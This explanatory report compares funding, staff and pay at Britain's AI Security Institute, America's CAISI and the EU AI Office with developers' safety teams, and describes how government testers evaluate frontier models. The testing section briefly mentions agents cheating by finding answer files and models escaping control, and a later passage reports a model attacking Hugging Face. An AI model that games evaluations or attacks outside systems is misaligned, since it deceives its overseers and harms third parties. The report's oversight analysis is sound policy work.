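# Budgets and staff of government AI testing bodies compared with developers' safety spending

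## The testing bodies, the developers' teams and what is being compared

A government AI testing body is a public team that measures what the most capable AI models can do, especially whether they could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, or could escape the control of the people running them. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union has the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, employ teams for the same purpose. The leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Comparing public and private resources helps show how much a government can find out about a model for itself and how much it has to rely on information from the company that built it.

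### How a government body tests a model

Anyone can put questions to a public chatbot, but the developer's filters and trained refusals hide part of what the model can do. Government teams therefore ask to use the model some weeks before release, to test a version without the refusals, and to see the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The AI Security Institute lists pre-release access among its main resources. Testers need no such arrangement for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. That is probably one reason why Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appear so often in the list of CAISI's output kept by NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs.

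The team then needs tests. A test of hacking skill might put the model inside a sealed copy of a company network and ask it to steal a file. A biology test might ask for a laboratory plan that specialists then grade. Testers build some of these themselves and borrow others, and AISI publishes much of its testing software, including a widely used toolkit called Inspect. The expertise for chemical, biological and nuclear questions is often elsewhere in government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects CAISI to develop such tests with the departments of energy and homeland security.

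The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a task with only a text prompt may succeed once it has a command line, somewhere to keep notes and permission to retry. Performance depends more and more on this surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, and IFP points out that testers have to experiment to find the setup that works best. Testers also need to repeat each task. If a model breaks into the test network on 5% of its attempts, a single attempt will most likely fail, but twenty independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and a real attacker can usually make that many.

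Evaluators still need to check scores against the transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did. IFP describes evaluators searching hundreds of pages of model reasoning to see whether the model brute-forced a solution, or failed only because the question was faulty. An agent may also have cheated, for instance by finding the answer file. This work is slow and requires skilled people, though models can now do some of the first reading.

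The last step is the report, much of which stays private because it describes dangerous abilities or an unreleased product. The developer can use the findings to strengthen its safeguards before launch, and ministers and officials get advice. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the Prime Minister, whose office published the letter the next day.

### AISI

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle explained that the word "security" suited a team concerned with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud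 and child sexual abuse, while other parts of the department dealt with bias and freedom of speech. He presented these as the priorities the team had always had. But he also reported two changes in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025): he had launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

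AISI moved to the Cabinet Office after the Prime Minister broke up its previous department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), on 22 July 2026 and shared out its functions. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the adoption of AI in the public sector moved with it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explains the transfer by the urgency of spreading AI through the Civil Service and gives no separate reason for moving a testing body. DSIT had also been responsible for both promoting and testing AI. The AI Security Institute's page on GOV.UK now lists it under the Cabinet Office, but the records of its funding for earlier years are under DSIT.

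AISI is a research organisation that developers work with by agreement, and it cannot fine a company or hold back a model. Besides testing models, its researchers study how to make them behave as intended, how to keep control of a model that does not, how well safeguards withstand attack and how AI might influence people's views. It also gives grants to outside scientists. Governments and developers hire from the same small pool of people, and several of AISI's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026 and then became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

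### CAISI

The American body has had three names in three years. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into CAISI. He presented the change as a break with the use of national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies are to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in official communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Nearly everything on record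 about its money and staff dates from its time as CAISI, so CAISI remains the practical name.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the duties of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is the industry's main point of contact in government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for possible backdoors, helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation the government considers unnecessary. These duties give it no power to compel developers to act.

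CAISI's budget understates what Washington spends on testing models, by an amount nobody has published, because a second track of testing runs outside CAISI. President Trump set up this track with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It covers advanced cyber abilities and relies on classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", and participating developers are then asked to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the same official set the standard and apply it.

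CAISI's position was unsettled in late 2026. It had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the AP story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The story also reports that the centre no longer publishes its research. It still publishes some documents, however, since NIST's list includes draft guidance under the centre's newest name, open for comment until February 2027.

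### The EU AI Office

The European Commission established the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force. The office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, not a separate agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The EU AI Office is established*. It is the only one of the three bodies that enforces a law. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) says the office has sole authority over the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so no national regulator shares it.

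The Commission's main powers are in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It can demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI did not affect them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out. A developer that turns AISI away loses some goodwill, while one that refuses the AI Office access for an evaluation risks a fine, though the office still needs staff who can evaluate models.

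Most of the EU AI Office works on things other than testing models. The European Commission lists six units, whose subjects include robotics, health and innovation policy. The AI Safety unit develops ways of testing for "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?*, the Regulation and Compliance unit handles investigations and penalties.

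### The developers' own teams

A developer's evaluation team follows the same steps as a government body but is better placed to carry them out. It knows the release date, and it can test a model during training, train a copy further to see what it might become, and ask the colleagues who built it why it did something odd. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out which dangerous capabilities each company looks for and what protections should follow when a model has them. The evaluation team supplies the measurements used to decide whether those protections are needed, and the company usually publishes a summary in a system card, the long document that accompanies a new model. The weakness of this arrangement is that the team works for the company that wants to release the model.

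Evaluation, which tests whether a model could, for example, help make a pathogen, is one of several activities that companies call safety. Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and to understand why it sometimes does not. Safeguards limit misuse of a deployed model. They include trained refusals, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring that catches users who split a request for a nerve agent into smaller, separate questions. Security protects the company from thieves and spies, above all by guarding the model's weights, since a stolen copy could be run without the safeguards. Content moderation, which companies tend to call trust and safety, deals with fraud, harassment, sexual images of children and other abuse by users.

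In practice, the same work often falls into more than one of these categories. Someone who spends a week attacking a filter is evaluating it, and also helps improve it once colleagues fix the weaknesses. Training from human feedback makes a model both safer and more pleasant to use, so a company could record the computing cost as either safety or product development.

### What the comparison counts

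No accounting rule defines safety spending, and a figure means little until one knows which activities it covers. Three senses are useful.

| Sense of "safety spending" | What a developer's figure includes | Nearest government counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities and behaviour | The testing teams of AISI and CAISI; the EU AI Office's AI Safety unit |
| Middle | Evaluation, alignment research and safeguards | AISI as a whole |
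| Wide | All of the above, plus security and trust work | None of the three; cyber agencies, police and online-safety regulators do parts of it |

A fair ratio compares figures from the same row. Comparing AISI's full budget with one company's evaluation team overstates the government's side, because AISI's budget also funds alignment research. Comparing a developer's broad figure with CAISI's budget can overstate the developer's side, since that figure may include a large number of moderators who never test models.

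A figure for a testing body's public funding may be the sum the government requested, the sum the legislature appropriated, or the outturn, which is what the body spent that year. For CAISI, the Associated Press reports $10 million a year, IFP calculates about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a two-year loan, and the president's request for 2027 is $27 million. In Britain, Parliament votes money to whole departments, so a figure for AISI is usually a department's allocation, not strictly an appropriation. Budgets may also exclude computing. AISI, for example, lists its priority access to Britain's public supercomputers separately from its annual funding.

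Staff numbers have the same problem. Headcount counts everyone once, while a full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working year, so a visiting researcher who comes in two days a week adds one to the headcount and 0.4 to the FTE. The gap could be large at CAISI, because NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* explains that it also works through guest researchers and non-profit partners. Technical staff are the people who build, run or analyse tests and research. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported a commissioner's answer to a parliamentary question, which put the EU AI Office's staff at more than 140, with only about 40 in the AI Safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, but that doesn't show how many of them test models.

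The purpose of the money and staff is testing depth, which means the skilled labour, computing and time that go into each risk area of each model. Depth depends partly on coverage, since a body that tests only for cyber and biological risks does not find out whether a model deceives its users. It also depends on staff-days. In a hypothetical example, if 50 testers each work 200 days a year and spend half that time on testing and half on building tools, they supply 5,000 staff-days of testing. Spread over ten models and five risk areas, that is 100 staff-days for each risk area of each model, or five people for four weeks. If the number of models doubles and the team does not grow, the five people have two weeks.

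The number of times a test can be repeated depends on the computing available, because each attempt at a long task can take an AI agent hours and be expensive. Too few attempts make the result imprecise. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails all of a hundred attempts, that upper limit falls to 3%.

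The rest of the work involves people. Specialists can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would help a competent chemist, which automatic scoring measures poorly. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do. NIST's draft guidance on running these studies is now open for comment. Each study needs participants, an ethics review and sometimes weeks in a laboratory, and extra computing does little to shorten it. A team that gets a model two weeks before release will usually have to go without an uplift study or rely on one done with an older model.

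## What government budget documents show

AISI has roughly five times as much money as CAISI. The British government planned to give AISI £60 million (about $80 million) in the financial year 2026-27, and announced a large addition in October 2026. CAISI had about $15 million in the American fiscal year 2026, part of which was a loan. Both bodies are small parts of much larger organisations, so most of these figures come from explanatory notes to those organisations' budgets. They show planned or authorised spending rather than actual spending.

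### Why Britain has three figures for one institute

The AI Security Institute lists its funding on its website as £66 million per financial year. In the memorandum explaining its budget request for 2026-27, DSIT (2026) planned £60 million for the institute, £9 million (13%) less than the previous year's final budget of £69 million. Each of these three figures is correct for a particular stage of the British budget cycle.

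The UK budget cycle begins with a Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets for several years ahead. Each spring, a department asks Parliament for the year's money in a Main Estimate, and later in the year it uses a Supplementary Estimate to request changes. After the year ends in March, the department publishes accounts showing what it actually spent, known as the outturn.

The £66 million is DSIT's initial allocation to AISI for 2025-26. It appears in DSIT's research allocations for that year and in the plan to 2029-30 that DSIT (2025) published in October. The figure on AISI's website is probably left over from that year. The same page still places AISI inside DSIT, which no longer exists.

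The October plan gave AISI £60 million a year for four years from 2026-27, £240 million in all. DSIT said in a footnote that this would "maintain current operations". Of the nine programmes in the plan, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU programmes had less money in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, rose from £184 million to £400 million. At 2% annual inflation, AISI's £60 million in 2029-30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026-27.

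AISI's budget at the end of 2025-26 was £69 million. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* shows that this was £3 million, or 4.5%, more than the first allocation. DSIT explained only changes of more than 10%, so it gave no reason for this one. It had announced in October that it would move research money between programmes during the year, so the extra may have come from a programme that underspent.

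The 13% fall is measured from one year's closing budget to the next year's opening plan. Between the two years' opening plans, the fall is £6 million, or 9%. The fall was decided before May 2026, since DSIT copied the £60 million from its October plan and attributed the decrease to the Spending Review.

The same table's figures for the Office for Life Sciences show how misleading this kind of comparison can be. The office started 2025-26 with a research budget of £129 million but lost most of it during the year, largely through transfers to the health department, the devolved governments and UKRI, the main public funder of research. The table shows a 1,084% rise from the remaining £22 million to £264 million, but DSIT expected more transfers out in 2026-27. AISI's £60 million could also rise or fall before the year ends.

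Parliament did not vote on the £60 million separately. The nearest subdivision of DSIT's budget covers AI, broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and several other areas, and has a capital budget of £451 million. DSIT provides the AISI figure as background because the Commons science committee asked for it, and warns that the table containing it is not a firm spending commitment.

The line also covers only research and development, as defined by the international statistical standard called Frascati. Some of AISI's costs, such as policy staff, may fall outside that definition, so the institute may cost more than £60 million. But AISI presents the matching £66 million as its funding without qualification, so any extra is probably small.

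### What AISI spent, and what it will have next

The performance analysis and financial review in DSIT's annual report and accounts for 2025-26, published in July (DSIT, 2026), give no separate figure for AISI's actual spending. They break down the department's £15.5 billion of spending into areas such as "Digital, Broadcasting, Media and Broadband", so AISI's £69 million cannot be identified.

The accounts give some indirect evidence of how much AISI spent. DSIT spent 99% of its capital budget, which includes research. Its AI Group underspent by £21.3 million, which DSIT attributed to a supercomputer project. So there is no sign that AISI spent much more or less than its budget, but £69 million is still a budget figure rather than reported spending.

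The Supplementary Estimate shows no research spending by AISI in 2024-25, although the institute had existed since November 2023 and was already testing models. DSIT's explanation is that AISI was established at the start of 2025-26. DSIT presumably recorded the 2024-25 costs under another heading, which makes AISI's research budget appear to rise from nothing to £69 million in a year.

AISI's actual spending for 2026-27 will be harder to trace because it changed departments partway through the year. When the government's cyber security teams moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, their budget followed in the Supplementary Estimate, and DSIT restated the figures for earlier years. If the Cabinet Office does the same for AISI, a revised figure should appear in early 2027.

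Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, asked for assurance that AISI would keep its momentum through the move, because twelve months of reorganisation would span about three generations of frontier models. The minister, Ruth Anderson, confirmed AISI's new home and said UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion budget, but the article reports no similar promise about AISI's funding.

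HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for developing technical standards. This equals half of the four-year plan. No period is given for the £120 million, while another item in the same package is listed as £10 million "per year", which suggests that the £120 million is not an annual sum.

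AISI's yearly budget depends heavily on how long the extra £120 million has to last. If the government spreads it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year would rise to £100 million. Over two years, it would double to £120 million. In either case, the government has dropped its plan to hold AISI at its current size after about a year.

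The rest of the package went to related work outside AISI, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. None of these sums is for testing models, so adding them to AISI's budget would overstate what Britain spends on evaluation.

### Computing that does not appear in the budget

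AISI's website also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing through the AI Research Resource (a set of public supercomputers for researchers) and the national exascale supercomputer programme. This figure is the value of machines that AISI shares with other users, so the institute cannot spend any of it on salaries.

The value of this access depends on how much machine time AISI uses, which AISI does not state on its website. If the machines last five years, a year's use of all of them is worth £300 million. Using 1% of that time would be worth £3 million a year to AISI, and using 10% would be worth £30 million, half its planned cash budget. A comparison that leaves out computing could therefore understate AISI's resources slightly or by a large amount.

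AISI can use public supercomputers to run open-weight models, train small research models and build tools. But a closed model normally runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so testers need the developer to give or sell them the computing. For example, HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which is more than three years of AISI's planned budget.

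Grants may make the total overstate what AISI spends on its own testing. AISI lists more than £15 million in grant funding for outside researchers. Any grants paid from its own budget add to safety research in general but leave less for its own testers.

### CAISI's appropriation and loan

The US fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, but Congress did not settle CAISI's funding until January 2026. In directions attached to the bill, the appropriations committees told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, with "up to $10,000,000" of this for expanding its AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

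Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole and a maximum for CAISI's part of it. NIST could have given CAISI less than $10 million and still followed the directions. Descriptions of the funding often omit the words "up to". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation omitted them in a letter that it and 25 other organisations sent to House appropriators in April 2026 (ARI, 2026). The signatories, who included safety groups, the software company Workday and an industry association, asked for an increase but did not name a sum.

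CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its funding may have stayed flat partly because the 2025 budget was a full-year continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly carries the previous year's funding forward.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation for the agency's budget and planning offices, shows that NIST's total funding rose from $1,157 million in 2025 to $1,847 million in 2026. But $663 million of the $690 million increase was for outside projects picked by members of Congress, many of them for construction. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, which covers its AI research, fell from $857 million to $844 million, so any increase for CAISI would have had to come from money for other laboratory work.

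CAISI's second source of money was a $10 million loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. IFP's total of about $15 million for 2026 includes half of the loan. This assumes an even split, but CAISI may have spent more of the loan in one year than in the other.

The loan also had a narrower purpose than CAISI's general budget: building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely. IFP notes that the fund approved it before the centre took on its present duties. Counting the loan is reasonable because this work is close to the core of what a testing body does, but the money was temporary. Without a replacement, the centre would begin 2027 with $10 million or $11 million, down more than a quarter from $15 million in 2026.

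### The request for 2027

President Trump asked Congress for a much larger sum for fiscal 2027. IFP puts the request at $27 million, with an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. Gates and Szakal put it at $28 million, with the same base and a $17 million expansion. Neither source explains the difference, or why the base is $11 million when the appropriation was at most $10 million. The $1 million difference between the two totals is too small to affect any comparison with AISI.

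The request is about 150% above the $11 million base, and 80% or a little more above the $15 million that includes the loan. According to Gates and Szakal, NIST would use the money to test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse the leading Chinese models, and assess the state of AI progress. Part of it would also support the adoption of American AI abroad, which is not testing. IFP adds that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models that were markedly better at autonomous cyber-attacks than earlier ones.

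The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. By 16 June 2026, when Gates and Szakal gave their presentation, the House version of the bill provided a similar amount, $725 million, and the Senate had not yet produced its version. The House would give $1,000 million to the account that contains the laboratories, more than the president requested, but $275 million of that is again for members' own projects. The presentation gives House figures only for NIST's main accounts, so it does not show whether CAISI would get its increase.

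Congress may not follow the president's request. For 2026, it gave the laboratories nearly $90 million more than the president had asked for, yet CAISI's funding stayed flat. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October. When Congress has not passed a full-year bill by then, a continuing resolution normally holds agencies close to the previous year's rate, which for CAISI would be about $10 million, without the loan.

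Some members of Congress want to go well beyond the request. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill to establish CAISI permanently in law, with $20 million a year. He questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, at a House science committee hearing in July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face. Obernolte told him that CAISI really needed "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios replied that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and said it was hard to recruit specialists who could earn far more in the private sector. FedScoop's report does not mention him endorsing a figure.

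When the committee considered the bill in June, Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that it was not possible to know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. The committee unanimously approved the bill with the original $20 million, which is less than the president requested for 2027. The bill would only authorise spending, and the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year.

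NIST could find more money for CAISI without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that the agency's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of the account that funds its laboratories, and suggests moving some of that money. However, Congress forbade NIST to cut any programme named in the 2026 directions without approval from congressional committees. The Department of Commerce also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff. Lent staff would be a benefit in kind, like AISI's computing, because they would add to CAISI's capacity while another agency paid their salaries.

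### The EU AI Office

As with CAISI, the AI Office's spending is hard to isolate because the office shares the budget of its parent directorate-general. Even a total for the whole office would not show how much it spends on testing, because most of its staff work on other things. A fair comparison with AISI's £60 million would use the salaries of the AI Safety unit plus the cost of contracts with outside experts who evaluate models.

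### The British and American figures in dollars

The table converts pounds at $1.342 for every year, so that currency movements do not look like changes in budget. The rate is implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave the £120 million as $161 million in October 2026. The financial years do not match exactly, because Britain's starts in April and America's in October.

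On these figures, AISI's planned budget for 2026-27 is 5.4 times CAISI's funding for 2026. If Congress grants the 2027 request for CAISI in full, the ratio falls to about three. It would rise back to nearly five if AISI's budget also increased to £100 million. These ratios compare total funding for each body, not just funding for its testing teams.

| Body and period | Original figure | US dollars | Type of figure |
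|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025-26 | £66 million | $88.6 million | First allocation; also the figure on AISI's website |
| AISI, 2025-26 | £69 million | $92.6 million | Final budget |
| AISI, 2026-27 | £60 million | $80.5 million | Planned, before the October 2026 addition |
| AISI, period not specified | £120 million | $161 million | Announced addition, not an annual sum |
| CAISI, fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $10 million a year | $10 million a year | Received, according to FedScoop; excludes the loan |
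| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | About $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the two-year loan |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | $27 million or $28 million | Requested by the president |
| CAISI, each year under Obernolte's bill | $20 million | $20 million | Proposed authorisation, approved in committee |

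## What governments say about their testing staff

AISI is the largest of the three testing bodies, with about 250 staff in August 2025 and more than 100 technical staff by July 2026. The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only 71 work in the two units that supervise developers of general-purpose models. CAISI has no published staff number but probably employs a few dozen people. These figures cover different groups, and none is a count of the people who test models.

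### Three figures for the EU AI Office

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the figures of 140 and 40 in a parliamentary reply in mid-2026. The Polish MEP Piotr Müller had asked how many officials worked on advanced models, after news of Anthropic's Mythos model raised doubts about the EU's technical capacity. The AI Safety unit's technical expertise is "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Agence Europe. That expertise is relevant to Mythos, which caused concern because of its hacking abilities, but the office would need other specialists for biological and chemical tests.

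The office also employs lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. The page still gives an older staff total of more than 125.

The figure of 71 staff comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (August 2026) and covers the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. If just over 40 of them work in AI Safety, about 30 work in Regulation and Compliance. Those 30 don't test models, though they matter for enforcement because a developer that refuses to cooperate will probably end up in a legal dispute. The 40 in AI Safety probably also include some people who don't test models, such as managers and those who write guidance.

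The EU can appear to have more or fewer staff than Britain, depending on which figures are compared. The table divides each EU figure by AISI's total staff and by its technical staff, using round numbers.

| EU AI Office staff | Compared with all AISI staff (250) | Compared with AISI technical staff (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole office (140) | 56% | 140% |
| AI Safety plus Regulation and Compliance (71) | 28% | 71% |
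| AI Safety only (40) | 16% | 40% |

The best comparison is between the EU AI Office's AI Safety unit and the technical staff of Britain's AISI, because both consist mainly of technical people who work on advanced models. On that basis, the EU has about 40% as many people as Britain. Comparing the whole AI Office with AISI's technical staff makes the EU's body look 40% larger than Britain's, while comparing the AI Safety unit with all of AISI makes it look about one-sixth the size.

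### Slow growth in Brussels

The AI Office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced at the start. In May 2024, the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Of the planned 140, 60 already worked for the Commission and it still had to find the other 80, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*

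By September 2025, the office had just over 125 people and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160 if nobody left. Going by Virkkunen's figure, it had gained only about 15 people by mid-2026.

The Commission now expects about 40 more contract posts in the two supervisory units during 2027, according to Politis. If it fills all of them and keeps its current staff, the units will have about 111 people. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported an earlier Commission plan to hire 53 people, some of whom would manage a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI products under supervision. The 40 posts may be part of the 53, so adding the two numbers could count the same jobs twice.

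Even 111 staff would fall short of two outside recommendations. The think tank Pour Demain concluded that the office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for its enforcement work, and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Lawfare reports this conclusion but not how Pour Demain calculated the 160. Axel Voss, a German MEP, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

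Both recommendations should be compared with the 71 people in the two supervisory units rather than the office's total of 140. The units have 44% of the staff Pour Demain recommended, while the office's total is close to that target. With 111 people, the units would have 69% of the staff Pour Demain recommended and 56% of what Voss wanted.

The office can also call on the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The panel could provide expertise that the AI Safety unit lacks. But its members are not full-time employees, so they add far less capacity than 60 full-time staff would.

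### AISI's technical staff

DSIT reported in July 2026 that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had grown to over 100 technical staff, and AISI's website gives the same figure. The most recent figure for total staff is from August 2025, when AISI said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical (about 36%), according to Transformer. If the total has not changed, the technical share is now at least 40%.

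That left about 160 people who were not technical staff, which is surprisingly high even though AISI has policy, operations and strategy teams and must manage grants and relations with developers, ministers and other governments. IFP estimated CAISI's staffing needs using a ratio of six to ten technical people for each support worker, which it said was in line with AISI and METR, an independent evaluator. At that ratio, 90 technical staff would need at most 15 support workers. IFP counts policy teams separately, which explains some of the gap, and AISI may define "technical" more narrowly than IFP.

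AISI's published figures don't divide its 100 technical staff into testers and other researchers. Some study alignment, control or how society could withstand misuse of AI, and may rarely test a new model. Others combine testing with other work. The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests models before release, builds simulated networks for them to attack and does longer research on open-weight models, according to the AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. No official figure gives the share of technical staff time that goes to testing. If it were half, AISI would have the equivalent of about 50 testers.

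The advert also shows that "technical staff" can be hard to define. The person hired will plan research projects with the team's engineers and keep the work moving, but need not be a machine learning researcher. AISI pays a "technical allowance" for the job, so it might count this person as technical, but another organisation could easily classify the job as operations.

### CAISI has no official headcount

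The closest official staffing figure for CAISI covers all of NIST's AI work. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions (82 full-time equivalents) for that work in 2026. NIST does not say how many of these are at CAISI.

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. This is the best current indication of CAISI's size, but it is a journalist's comparison rather than an official count. If the comparison uses AISI's total staff of about 250, CAISI has at most about 80 people.

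CAISI's budget suggests a much lower number. NIST has requested $16 million to add 34 positions to the centre, or about $470,000 per position, including equipment, contracts and other costs. At that rate, CAISI's roughly $15 million for 2026 would support about 32 people. The real number could be higher if other parts of NIST pay for some of the staff, or lower if CAISI spends more on contractors and computing.

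NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams, which work on the security of AI agents, measurement of AI in real use, chemistry and biology, cyber-attacks, frontier models in general, and partnerships with industry. If 32 people were split evenly among them, each team would have about five members, and one person leaving or taking a month off would remove about a fifth of the team responsible for biological tests.

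The 34 requested positions give a better idea of what CAISI's staff do. By title, 29 are technical and five are for managers, analysts and support workers, a ratio close to the bottom of IFP's range. Only seven titles refer directly to testing or attack skills: five AI evaluations scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Many of the research scientists and engineers would probably run tests too, so seven is a minimum.

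If Congress approves the 34 posts requested for CAISI in 2027, NIST expects them to be empty for a quarter of the year on average while it recruits, so it counts them as 25 full-time equivalents.

### Pay

Government testing bodies compete for staff with companies that pay several times as much. The table below shows annual pay for comparable jobs, with pounds converted to dollars at $1.342 per pound.

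| Post | Annual pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $55,000–$120,000 | Job adverts, 2025 |
| AISI, level 3 | $87,000–$101,000 | £65,000–£75,000, including allowance |
| AISI, level 5 | $141,000–$154,000 | £105,000–£115,000, including allowance |
| AISI, level 7 | $195,000 | £145,000, including allowance |
| CAISI, most of the requested technical posts | $143,913 | NIST pay band IV |
| CAISI, senior requested technical posts | $169,279 | NIST pay band V |
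| Top of the ordinary US civil service scale | $195,200 | Grade GS-15, step 10, Washington, 2025 |
| New PhD at an AI company | About $390,000 | Twice the US government cap |
| Technical worker at a leading AI company | $1 million or more | Total package, not only salary |

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap for most government workers. The $390,000 figure for new PhDs assumes that this cap is $195,200. The last row is from Transformer, which reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. AISI's best-paid specialists therefore earn about half as much as many new PhDs in industry and a fifth or less of what some experienced workers earn.

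AISI narrows the gap by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605, bringing total pay to £145,000. AISI also advertised the programme manager job outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and technology jobs. But the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. At the top level it is worth about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to total pay.

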